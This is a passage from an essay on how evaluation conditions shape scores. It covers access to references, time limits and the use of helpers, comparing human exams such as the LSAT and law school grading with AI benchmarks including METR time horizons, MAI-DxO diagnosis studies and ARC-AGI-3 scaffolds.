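"With tools" also covers several things. Mythos Preview could search the web, open pages and run code, and it could work through up to three million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), with older material condensed along the way. Its testers blocked pages known to discuss the exam, in case they contained the answers. The rise of 7.9 points could come from looking up facts, using code for calculations, or having more tokens to work with. An evaluator could separate these by running four versions with the same token budget: no tools, search only, code only, and both. If code alone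 produced most of the rise, the model had needed help with calculation more than with finding facts.

Models differ in how they use tools, much as students differ in how they search. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 161 tasks about scientific images, and models can run code and inspect the images as they work. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, but Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. More intelligent models tended to make fewer calls. The number of calls is therefore a poor guide to how much a model benefits from its tools, and measuring that benefit requires running the test again without them.

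The finding that books raise scores when preparation stays the same seems to carry over from people to AI. It is less certain that rankings also stay the same with or without books. The doctors in the UpToDate trial had trained in one profession, and many had probably used such references for years. AI developers may put very different amounts of effort into training their models to use tools, and a benchmark without tools doesn't measure those differences.

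### What a model remembers from training

A closed-book test doesn't cut a language model off from the library as fully as it does a person, because even without tools the model has in effect read most of the library and remembers part of it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training text well, and the weights end up retaining much of what the text contained.

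How much a model remembers seems to depend on its size. The AA-Omniscience benchmark tests what models know and how often they hallucinate, or give a false answer as if it were true. The Decoder reports that among models with publicly available weights, accuracy on this benchmark is strongly linked to size. One would expect this if weights store facts.

Closed-book exams may overrate models, although the usual complaint is that they underrate people who would do well with books. Much of a model's score on a knowledge test may come from facts that anyone with a browser could find, which are less useful at work than in an exam. The score is also weaker evidence of other abilities than a person's score would be. A doctor who can answer 90% of the questions on a medical exam has usually spent years with patients as well, and the exam predicts how she will work partly because the knowledge and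 the experience come together. A model can have the knowledge without the experience, so a hospital that interprets a model's 90% as it would a doctor's may overrate what the model can do on a ward.

This is consistent with the scores on Humanity's Last Exam, where models did worse without tools. A closed-book score underestimates how well a model would answer the same questions with tools, but it may overestimate how well the model would do different work, such as finding out why a hospital's waiting times rose in March, when the answer isn't in the model's weights or any library and has to be worked out from the hospital's own records.

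Memory in the weights is also less dependable than a book. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted an answer, instead of declining, on 72.6% of the AA-Omniscience questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5. If a model with Fable 5.1's rate gets 60 out of 100 questions right, it will answer another 29 wrongly and decline only 11. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would give it 60 whether it answered the other questions wrongly or declined them, but someone who relies on its answers will be misled 29 times. A person at work can look up a dose she isn't sure of, and so can an agent with search, if it recognises that it isn't sure.

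There is little evidence for the plausible argument that closed-book tests overrate models, and there is some evidence against it. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 40 on AA-Omniscience, seven points above the previous leader. According to The Decoder, it also came first on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of realistic office work, and on tests of agents that write code and use tools. For this model at least, knowledge and practical skill went together. However, these results only show how models rank against each other, and don't show how much the best of them can do on the job.

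### Doctors with and without references against an AI

When an evaluator compares AI with people, the result also depends on what the people could consult. Microsoft has tested its diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, against doctors both with and without letting them consult outside resources. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published between 2017 and 2025, into simulations. Each simulation starts with two or three sentences about a patient. The doctor or AI then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases only the findings requested, and another model grades the diagnosis.

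MAI-DxO is a scaffold in which one model plays a panel of five doctors. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting. The physicians it was compared with had a median of 12 years' experience. They worked without references and diagnosed 20% correctly, so Microsoft could report that its system was four times as accurate.

Like the doctors, the AI had no way to look anything up, since it could only ask questions, order tests and diagnose. But o3 had a great deal of medical text in its weights, possibly including some of these cases. Nori and colleagues kept back the 56 most recent cases partly to check for this, since many of them appeared after the models' training data ended. New cases prevent a model from recalling the diagnosis, but it can still use what it remembers from textbooks, so a ban on references probably handicaps a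 doctor much more than the model.

In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). This time, some of the doctors could use textbooks and search the web. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, gives these results for the hard cases:

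| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 22% |
| Doctors with textbooks and web search | 36% |
| MAI-DxO | 83% |

The effect of books is better judged within the *Science* study, which has its own figure for doctors without references, than by comparing the 20% from 2025 with the 36% from 2026. Both studies used 304 hard cases from the same journal, apparently the same ones, but the preprint treated the newest 56 as its test set, and the two studies may have given doctors different selections. The AI had also changed. According to Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a report in the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, MAI-DxO now did best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

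Access to textbooks and the web raised the doctors' accuracy by 14 points, though they still got almost two thirds of the cases wrong. MAI-DxO's lead over them fell from 61 points to 47, or from 3.8 times their accuracy to 2.3 times. Banning references therefore underrated the doctors by a lot relative to their own score, but it accounted for less than a quarter of the original gap between them and the AI.

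The choice of cases also affects the size of MAI-DxO's lead over doctors. On more typical cases, drawn from US emergency admissions, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the doctors 47%. Its score was about the same as on the hard cases, but its lead fell to 33 points.

These results are some evidence against the idea that exams overrate models in particular. Nori and colleagues warn that multiple-choice quizzes "risk overstating model competence" because they present all the findings at once. Yet o3 without the panel still scored 78.6% when it had to ask for each finding, far above the practising doctors, who must have passed medical exams of their own. If exams overrate o3 for this kind of work, they overrate the doctors at least as much. The simulation is still very different from a ward, because every finding arrives as clear text and nobody has to examine a frightened patient.

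For a hospital considering the system, 36% is a better baseline than 22%, because the hospital's doctors have textbooks and the web. It may still be too low. As Сизов points out, cases this hard normally go to specialists or teams of doctors, and the comparison included neither.

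## Setting the time limit

Looking things up takes time, so an evaluator who allows books or tools also has to decide how long candidates get to use them.

### Speed tests and power tests

In a pure speed test, the questions are so easy that everyone could answer them all correctly with enough time, so the score depends on how many a person finishes before time runs out. A pure power test has no time limit and its questions range from easy to hard, so the score depends on what a person can answer at any pace. Margolis and Feinberg's *Integrating Timing Considerations to Improve Testing Practices* (2020) explains that most real exams mix the two because untimed exams are expensive to run. Speededness, the degree to which scores depend on pace, is therefore often an unintended result of scheduling.

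*The LSAT, Law School Exams and Meritocracy* (Henderson, 2004) gives an invented example of two people taking the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a multiple-choice test of reading and reasoning that American law schools use to select students. Anderson answers all 101 questions and gets 82 right. Benton has time for only 80 and gets 78 of them right, then guesses the other 21 at random and gets four more. Both score 82, but Benton got 98% of the questions he worked on right, compared with 81% for Anderson. With another half hour, Benton would probably have scored much higher than Anderson.

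Test developers usually check for speededness by counting how many people reach the end. Under a rule of thumb from the 1950s, a test is unspeeded if everyone reaches at least three quarters of the questions and 80% reach the last one. Benton would count as reaching the end, because he marked an answer to every question. Henderson cites an analysis of response times on a computerised test with questions much like the LSAT's. Only 15% of people failed to reach the last question, but up to 53% guessed rapidly.

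Early psychologists thought that time limits did no harm because they believed that quick people were also the able ones. In 1923, Ruch and Koerth gave 122 people a US Army mental test. Everyone wrote in black pencil until the normal time was up, in blue for the same time again, and then in red for as long as they liked. The black-pencil scores correlated at 0.945 with the final ones, so the extra time hardly changed how people ranked. But as Davidson and Carroll pointed out in 1945, the final scores included the black-pencil answers that people hadn't changed, so the test was largely being correlated with itself. They also recorded how quickly people finished, and found that speed and ability were separate and that timed scores reflected both.

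A better method is to assign people at random to different time limits. The National Board of Medical Examiners did this with a licensing exam for doctors, and Margolis and Feinberg's book reports that scores rose with more time, especially among low scorers. A tight limit therefore made candidates look less able than they were, especially those most likely to be near the pass mark.

### Whether slow candidates are weaker candidates

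*The myth that slow test‐takers are worse students* (2026) argues against time limits, claiming that pace is unrelated to ability. It suggests that any teacher of a large class can check this by giving students as long as they need, noting the order in which they hand in their papers, and comparing that order with their marks. Teachers and researchers who have done this have repeatedly found that slow students do as well as fast ones on average. If so, a time limit adds construct-irrelevant variance by lowering some students' marks for a reason unrelated to what they know.

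The order in which students leave a test is a rough measure of their speed. Some may leave early because they have given up, and others may stay late to check everything twice, which could hide a real link between speed and ability. But studies that measured speed more directly have also found little connection. In one that Henderson cites, 93 people took an intelligence test, and their speed correlated with their accuracy at −0.01.

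Some jobs need speed, which is the usual argument for time limits, but this justifies a limit only if it resembles the one at work. A law professor quoted by Henderson defends rushed exams by pointing out that lawyers often work under severe time pressure. Henderson's own example is a lawyer who has ten days to write a brief while other clients keep calling, which is a different kind of pressure from a three-hour exam. He also looked for a link between fast exams and quick thinking in court. Among 41 students who took a class on arguing appeals, LSAT scores had no statistically significant correlation with marks for oral argument, although with so few students he could easily have missed a modest one.

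So the reply works for some tests, such as one for emergency doctors, because a correct answer is useless to the patient if it comes too late. For the hospital report, a weekend is closer than three hours to the time the job allows.

### Law school grades with and without time pressure

In his own study, Henderson examined whether a time limit changes how candidates rank. He obtained grades for 379 graduates of an elite national law school and 604 graduates of a middle-ranking regional one, then sorted the grades by assessment format. In-class exams lasted about three hours. Take-home exams lasted eight hours at the national school and usually 24 at the regional one, and papers had no comparable limit. He reasoned that if the LSAT partly measures speed, it should predict grades best where speed matters most.

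These are the correlations for first-year grades:

| School and format | LSAT | College grades |
|---|---|---|
| National, in-class exams | .236 | .291 |
| National, take-home exams | .107 | .270 |
| National, papers | .006 | .200 |
| Regional, in-class exams | .480 | .269 |
| Regional, take-home exams | .310 | .102 |
| Regional, papers | .347 | .324 |

At both schools, the LSAT predicted grades on in-class exams better than grades in the other two formats. At the national school it had no relation to grades on papers, while college grades predicted the three formats more evenly. Henderson concludes that a significant part of the LSAT's power to predict law school grades comes from speed and not from reasoning. If he is right, an admission test can correlate highly with later grades partly because both measure speed.

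He found some support for this within a single format. At the national school, the LSAT correlated at .270 with in-class essay exams of five pages or more and at .190 with shorter ones. Students normally had about three hours for either, so the longer exams presumably left less time to think. But they also required more reading, which the LSAT tests.

### Could noisy grades produce the same pattern?

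There is a duller explanation. If take-home grades are less reliable than in-class grades, anything will correlate with them less. The standard formula for this effect, which is called attenuation, is

*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*ₓ × *R*ᵧ)

Here *R*ₓ and *R*ᵧ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If the true correlation between a perfectly reliable test and grades with a reliability of 0.36 is 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

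The first-year averages at these schools did differ in reliability, if only because students had taken so few take-homes. At the national school, a student's in-class average covered 6.7 grades, the take-home average 1.5 and the paper average one. At the regional school, the numbers were 5.6, one and two. If any two grades in the same format correlate at ρ, then an average of *k* of them has a reliability of

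*R* = *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.4 for every format. The national school's in-class averages then have a reliability of 0.82 and its take-home averages 0.50. Even if both formats measured exactly the same thing, the LSAT's correlation would fall from .236 to .236 × √(0.50/0.82), or about .18. The same calculation for the other formats gives:

| School and format | LSAT, expected | LSAT, actual | College grades, expected | College grades, actual |
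|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, take-home exams | .18 | .107 | .23 | .270 |
| National, papers | .17 | .006 | .21 | .200 |
| Regional, take-home exams | .34 | .310 | .19 | .102 |
| Regional, papers | .41 | .347 | .23 | .324 |

At the regional school, the small number of grades explains most of the drop in the LSAT's correlation with first-year take-home grades, so speed can explain little of it. Only 153 students there took a take-home exam in their first year, so the difference between the expected correlation of .34 and the observed .310 is well within chance. The national school's take-home correlation, .107 instead of the expected .18, might also be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the result on its papers, where the correlation of .006 is about three standard errors below the expected .17.

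Noisy grading should also lower the correlation with college grades by the same proportion. Henderson similarly argues that the steadiness of this correlation rebuts the charge that take-home grading is too subjective. The national school's results largely support him. College grades correlated 93% as strongly with take-home grades as with in-class exam grades, and 69% as strongly with paper grades, whereas the LSAT's figures were 45% and 3%. But the regional school's first-year take-homes showed the opposite pattern, with only 38% for college grades and 65% for the LSAT.

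The figures for all three years support Henderson more, since by then students had more grades in each format. At the regional school, the LSAT's correlation was .453 with in-class exams and .182 with take-homes, a drop too large for the number of grades to explain. The correlation for college grades also fell, from .323 to .191, so each take-home grade was probably noisier too. Henderson warns that few teachers set take-homes, so those teachers' quirks could have affected the result.

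He appears to overstate the statistical significance of his results. He reports that the national school's first-year gap between .236 and .107 is significant at the 1% level, but his significance levels match a calculation that treats every grade as a separate observation, when the thousands of grades came from only a few hundred students. Counted by student, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, or somewhat more after accounting for the same students having taken both formats. The gap between in-class exams and papers is convincing at both schools whether one counts grades or students.

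Range restriction also complicates the comparison. A test predicts less well in a group whose scores are all similar, and 90% of the national school's students had LSAT scores of 161 or higher. The LSAT correlated with final grades at .194 across the school, but at .476 among transfer students, whose scores varied more. This helps explain why the national school's LSAT correlations are lower throughout the table, but not why they differ between formats, since mostly the same students took all three. Henderson argues that range restriction even makes speed more important, because students who reason about equally well may still differ a lot in pace.

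The biggest problem is that the formats differ in more than time. Papers also reward good prose and a good choice of topic. At the regional school, the LSAT correlated at .347 with first-year legal writing but only .106 with second-year legal writing and .124 with elective papers. None of these was a three-hour exam, so a time limit can't explain the differences. A cleaner study would randomly assign half a class three hours and the other half eight for the same law exam, then compare how well the LSAT predicts each half's marks.

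The study shows that students rank differently depending on the format. At the national school, the student with the best grades on papers had an LSAT score in the bottom 2% of the sample and below-average grades on in-class exams. Henderson suspects that papers and take-home exams are closer to legal practice, and he may well be right. But his only outcomes are law school grades, so he can't tell which ranking a law firm should trust.

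### Clock time, computing budgets and human time

For an AI agent, "time" can mean how long the agent runs, how much computation it may use, or how long the task would take a person.

An agent's running time depends partly on its hardware, and the same model can produce the same answer in half the time on faster computers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, therefore gives no exact running times, though it reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. A clock-time limit makes sense for jobs that have one, such as answering a customer on the phone. For other jobs, it makes the result depend on the speed of the hardware as well as the model's ability.

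The computing budget is a better counterpart to an exam's time limit. An evaluator usually sets it in tokens, steps or money, and an agent that reaches the limit must stop even if it hasn't finished. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that every model studied did better with a larger token budget. Most stopped improving far below the maximum budget, so the test was close to a power test. An evaluator can check for speededness by raising the budget until scores stop rising.

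A test with too small a budget underestimates any model that would have succeeded with a larger one. The budget may also be needlessly small. More than 80% of the successful runs that Kwa and colleagues studied cost less than a tenth of what a software engineer would have cost for the same task, so a company would have paid for longer attempts.

A small budget could also change the order of models, just as a short exam would put Benton behind Anderson. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed far more tool calls than GPT-6.1 Sol to reach almost the same score on scientific images, so a cap on tool calls could put Sol well ahead, even though neither model's ability to read images would have changed. More time raises scores for AI as it does for people, at least for the models that Kwa and colleagues tested. It is not yet known how often the budget changes the order of models, but evaluators could find out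 with little extra work by publishing scores at several budgets.

### The mathematics of the time horizon

The time a task would take a person measures how hard the task is and does not limit how long the agent can work. METR uses it to calculate an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a stated rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might spend 20 minutes on a task that would take a person two hours, and might run for two days on another task without achieving anything.

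To measure horizons, Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that ranged from picking out a file to projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average.) Each agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

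*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

*P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and *P* is one half. The slope β sets how quickly *P* falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same S shape as in the item response model for the doctors' exam, with the logarithm of *h* as the ability and the logarithm of *t* as the difficulty. The main difference is that the difficulty here comes from timing people, while the exam model estimates it from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

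Two published horizons are enough to work out the whole curve. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken: 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so

(59/15)^β = 4, which gives β = ln 4 / ln 3.93 ≈ 1.01

A 16-hour task takes a person 960 minutes, which is 16.3 times the horizon. The predicted chance of success is therefore 1 / (1 + 16.3^1.01), or about 5.6%. For an eight-hour task it is 11%.

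The slope matters a great deal this far from the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' results, found them only about three times shorter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of completing the 16-hour task would be 10% with a ratio of six and 3% with a ratio of three. A model's 50% horizon alone is a poor guide to how it will do on much longer tasks, or on short tasks where a company needs it to succeed nearly every time.

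### How the curve fares on eight-hour tasks

One can check these predictions against RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from 2024 that Kwa and colleagues included in their suite. In one task, the agent has to make a training script run faster without changing what it does. In another, it has to repair a language model with scrambled internal representations of words.

RE-Bench gave people a fixed eight hours to do as well as possible, whereas most of the other tasks set a target for people to reach as fast as they could. An agent succeeded on RE-Bench if it matched the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

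Most models from 2023 and 2024 almost never succeeded on the seven long tasks. GPT-4o succeeded in none of its attempts, o1 in 7% and the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4%, while its curve predicts 11% for eight-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 then reached 40%. Its horizon was 110 minutes, and with the same slope as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, its curve would predict only 18%. Errors of this size are unsurprising with seven tasks, but they show how much a forecast for long tasks can depend on which ones are chosen.

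Another problem is that the curve assumes each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without this assumption. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily for longer ones. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes falls in the range where difficulty hardly rose, so it is also an unreliable basis for the slope of its curve.

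### Whose hours a horizon counts

METR warns against treating the horizon as an experienced employee's working time, because the people it timed were skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from their own software to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained it, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An agent with a horizon of 90 minutes might therefore replace only 5 to 18 minutes of work by someone who knows the code.

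An agent's chance of success also varies widely among tasks as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on each task, it would have solved 98% of them at least once in six attempts. Instead, about a third would have remained unsolved however often it tried, so it is useful for a company to know which kind of task it has.

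A horizon of eight hours also doesn't mean that an agent equals a person who has eight hours. Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for their human contractors in the same way and got only about an hour and a half, although the contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task. By that raw figure, o3 had already overtaken the contractors in 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to a task they could finish. That is plausible, but it means that nobody has a good human figure to compare with the models' horizons.

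Finally, METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with complete instructions and results that a program can check. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work. The hospital report might take a person three days, but a three-day horizon on software tasks would be weak evidence that an agent could write the report.

The choice of tasks affects a model's measured horizon even within software. In January 2026, METR replaced its suite with a larger one that shared most of the old tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Yet the seven models with published figures from both suites stayed in the same order, from Claude Opus 4.5 at the top to the oldest GPT-4 at the bottom. Horizons seem better for ranking models that are far apart than for stating what any of them can do. This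 is a problem because the appeal of a horizon is that it describes a model's ability in hours.

### Horizons of a day and longer

The level has become harder to measure as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 literally, partly because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. If the slope is 1, the model's chance of completing a 16-hour task is 43%, but the interval allows anything from 25% to 80%. By May, METR had posted a notice on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

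METR then added much longer tasks and published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, written for the news site Paktechstan, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope is again 1, such a model would complete a 16-hour task 71% of the time. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, less than two years earlier, was 5.6%.

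The update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A bigger budget may not help with such work, because an agent that can't tell a good design from a bad one can't tell whether to keep working on it. An employer can reasonably give one of these models a week's worth of programming if tests can show whether the code works, but the same time horizon doesn't justify letting the model decide what to build.

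## Allowing helpers and deciding whose ability is scored

A student who has a whole weekend for the hospital report also has time to ask other people about it. If the rules allow this, her mark reflects what she and her helpers can do together, which may be quite different from what she can do alone.

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, in *Partners in Cognition* (1991), distinguish effects *with* a technology, which people gain while working in partnership with it, from effects *of* it, which they keep when they later work without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* uses the example of a metronome. A pianist may play more rhythmically while it ticks, or may have become a more rhythmic player who no longer needs it.

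Telling these effects apart takes several tests. Suppose a student scores 50 on a set of statistics problems. After a term with a program that suggests which analysis to run, she scores 80 on similar problems with the program and 58 without it. The program raises her score by 22 points while she has it. At most eight points come from having used it, since she might have improved over the term anyway. Neither figure can be calculated from the 80 alone. The 80 is good evidence of how she would do at a hospital only if the hospital has the program. Salomon and colleagues argue that both kinds of effect depend on how mindfully the person engages with the technology. A student who accepts every suggestion without thinking might score 60 with the same program, so the 80 doesn't measure the program alone.

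An unchanged AI model retains nothing from using tools, so any gain is lost when the scaffold is removed unless someone saves the notes or code the model produced. For AI, then, the evaluator mainly has to decide which helpers to count.

### Students alone and in groups

In a two-stage exam, students first answer the questions alone and hand in their papers. They then answer the same questions in small groups, with one answer sheet per group. The lecturer gets an individual score and a group score for the same people on the same material.

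Groups usually do much better. Michaelsen, Watson and Black (1989), in *A Realistic Test of Individual Versus Group Consensus Decision Making*, compared individual and group scores for 222 student teams that worked together during a course. The team beat its own best member 97% of the time. That sounds as if the teams worked out answers that no member could have found alone, but Tindale and Larson objected in 1992 that ordinary group behaviour could produce the same result. Suppose three students each get 70% of the questions right, with their mistakes falling independently, and the group simply votes. The chance that at least two of them are right is

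0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The group scores 78% and beats all three members, although nobody has explained anything to anybody.

Group scores are a poor guide to individual ability. They can't distinguish members of the same group, who all get the same mark. How well they distinguish students in different groups depends on how the lecturer forms the groups and how the groups reach their answers. If the lecturer forms groups of *n* students at random and each group's score follows its members' average ability, a student's ability has a correlation of 1/√*n* with the group score. In groups of four that is 0.5, so the abler of two students from different groups has the higher group mark only about two-thirds of the time. If the score instead follows the strongest member's ability, the correlation falls to about 0.36.

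This also makes free-riding easy, so lecturers tend to give the group stage little weight. A common scheme counts the individual score *I* for 85% and the group score *G* for 15%, and ignores the group score if it would lower the total:

total = the larger of *I* and 0.85 × *I* + 0.15 × *G*

In a group that scores 90, a member who got 40 alone ends up with 47.5, and one who got 80 ends up with 81.5. The weaker student gains 7.5 points and the stronger one 1.5, but they stay in the same order. Students in different groups can change places. Someone who got 45 alone and whose group scored 55 finishes with 46.5, a point behind the student who got 40.

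A group project has no individual stage, so some lecturers ask members to rate each other's contributions. They then multiply the group's mark by each person's rating divided by the group's average rating. If a report earns 70 and three members have ratings of 3, 4 and 5, their marks are 52.5, 70 and 87.5. This punishes free-riders, but the ratings measure effort and popularity as well as skill. An employer who wants to know whether one of the three can analyse data would learn more from a short test taken alone.

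### Two scores for the same model

A model's first helper is its scaffold, and the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows how much a scaffold can matter. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. They avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

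In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, a result that ARC Prize confirmed, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The gap was even wider for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* covers in detail:

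| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. Before each move, the model can reason at length in text that would help it with the next move, such as a theory of what the red squares do. The standard setup gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chose to write down. This is a bit like making a student write the hospital report with no memory of the previous day except her notebook. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it uses compaction, which condenses older material when the text gets too long.

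With better memory, the model also needed less reasoning. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across its levels of reasoning effort. On the adapted setup, every level scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. Much of the model's reasoning on the standard setup probably went into working out the same things again, so an evaluator who tried only that setup might have overestimated how much reasoning the games require. The adapted runs cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the highest level on the standard setup.

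OpenAI had complained about this in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction turned on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that evaluators should use these settings because its own products do. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By September ARC Prize was publishing both scores, and its testing policy now describes them as answers to different questions.

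GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% score is for comparing it with other companies' models under the same conditions, while its 100% score shows what it can do with the memory features OpenAI built for it. Neither score measures the model alone, since the standard setup is also a scaffold. Identical treatment may also handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to have their earlier reasoning available, so removing it could hurt them more than a model that had learned to write thorough notes.

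Comparing scores from different columns can be misleading. Mowshowitz reports in another post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Fable looks far behind when that score is compared with Astra's 100%, but it leads Astra by almost nine points on the standard setup. Mixing the columns also exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the era of artificial general intelligence because of GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%. Sol's official score was 7.8%, so the apparent rise between the two models is 92 points. If the standard setup stayed the same over the summer, only 55 of those points came from the new model, and the other 37 came from changing the setup.

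Comparisons with people need the same care. ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, the median for people who completed each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and OpenAI estimates that the average participant would score 48%. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. The participants had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so the adapted setup matches their conditions more closely in this respect.

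A scaffold can also contain answers that a person worked out in advance. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-crafted scaffold for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% largely measures the skill of whoever wrote the scaffold. Retained reasoning and compaction are different because they contain no strategies for these games and would be equally available for other work. A third setup, which let GPT-6 Astra run code, falls somewhere in between. The model wrote its own maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat and patrolling guards. ARC Prize treats that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. But because the model wrote the tools, they are better evidence of its ability than a solver supplied by a person would be.

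### When the helper is the user

When people use a chatbot, the result also depends on what they type and how they interpret the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache, from a set of ten written with doctors. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use.

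The models also did the task alone, with the full scenario in front of them:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. The models clearly had enough medical knowledge to name the conditions, so the loss of at least 60 points occurred during the conversations. Some users left out important symptoms. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user didn't include it in their final answer.

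A health service that relied on the 94.9% figure would therefore have badly overestimated how much the chatbot would help patients. Bean and colleagues found that neither medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients predicted the failures they saw with real people. This is another reason for caution about Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, which used simulated cases.

The experiment was limited because participants acted out a written scenario instead of describing their own symptoms, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that can do little to close the gap, since the tested models already got 95% of the answers right. Better questions and one clear recommendation from the model might help a lot more, but testing this would take another experiment with people.

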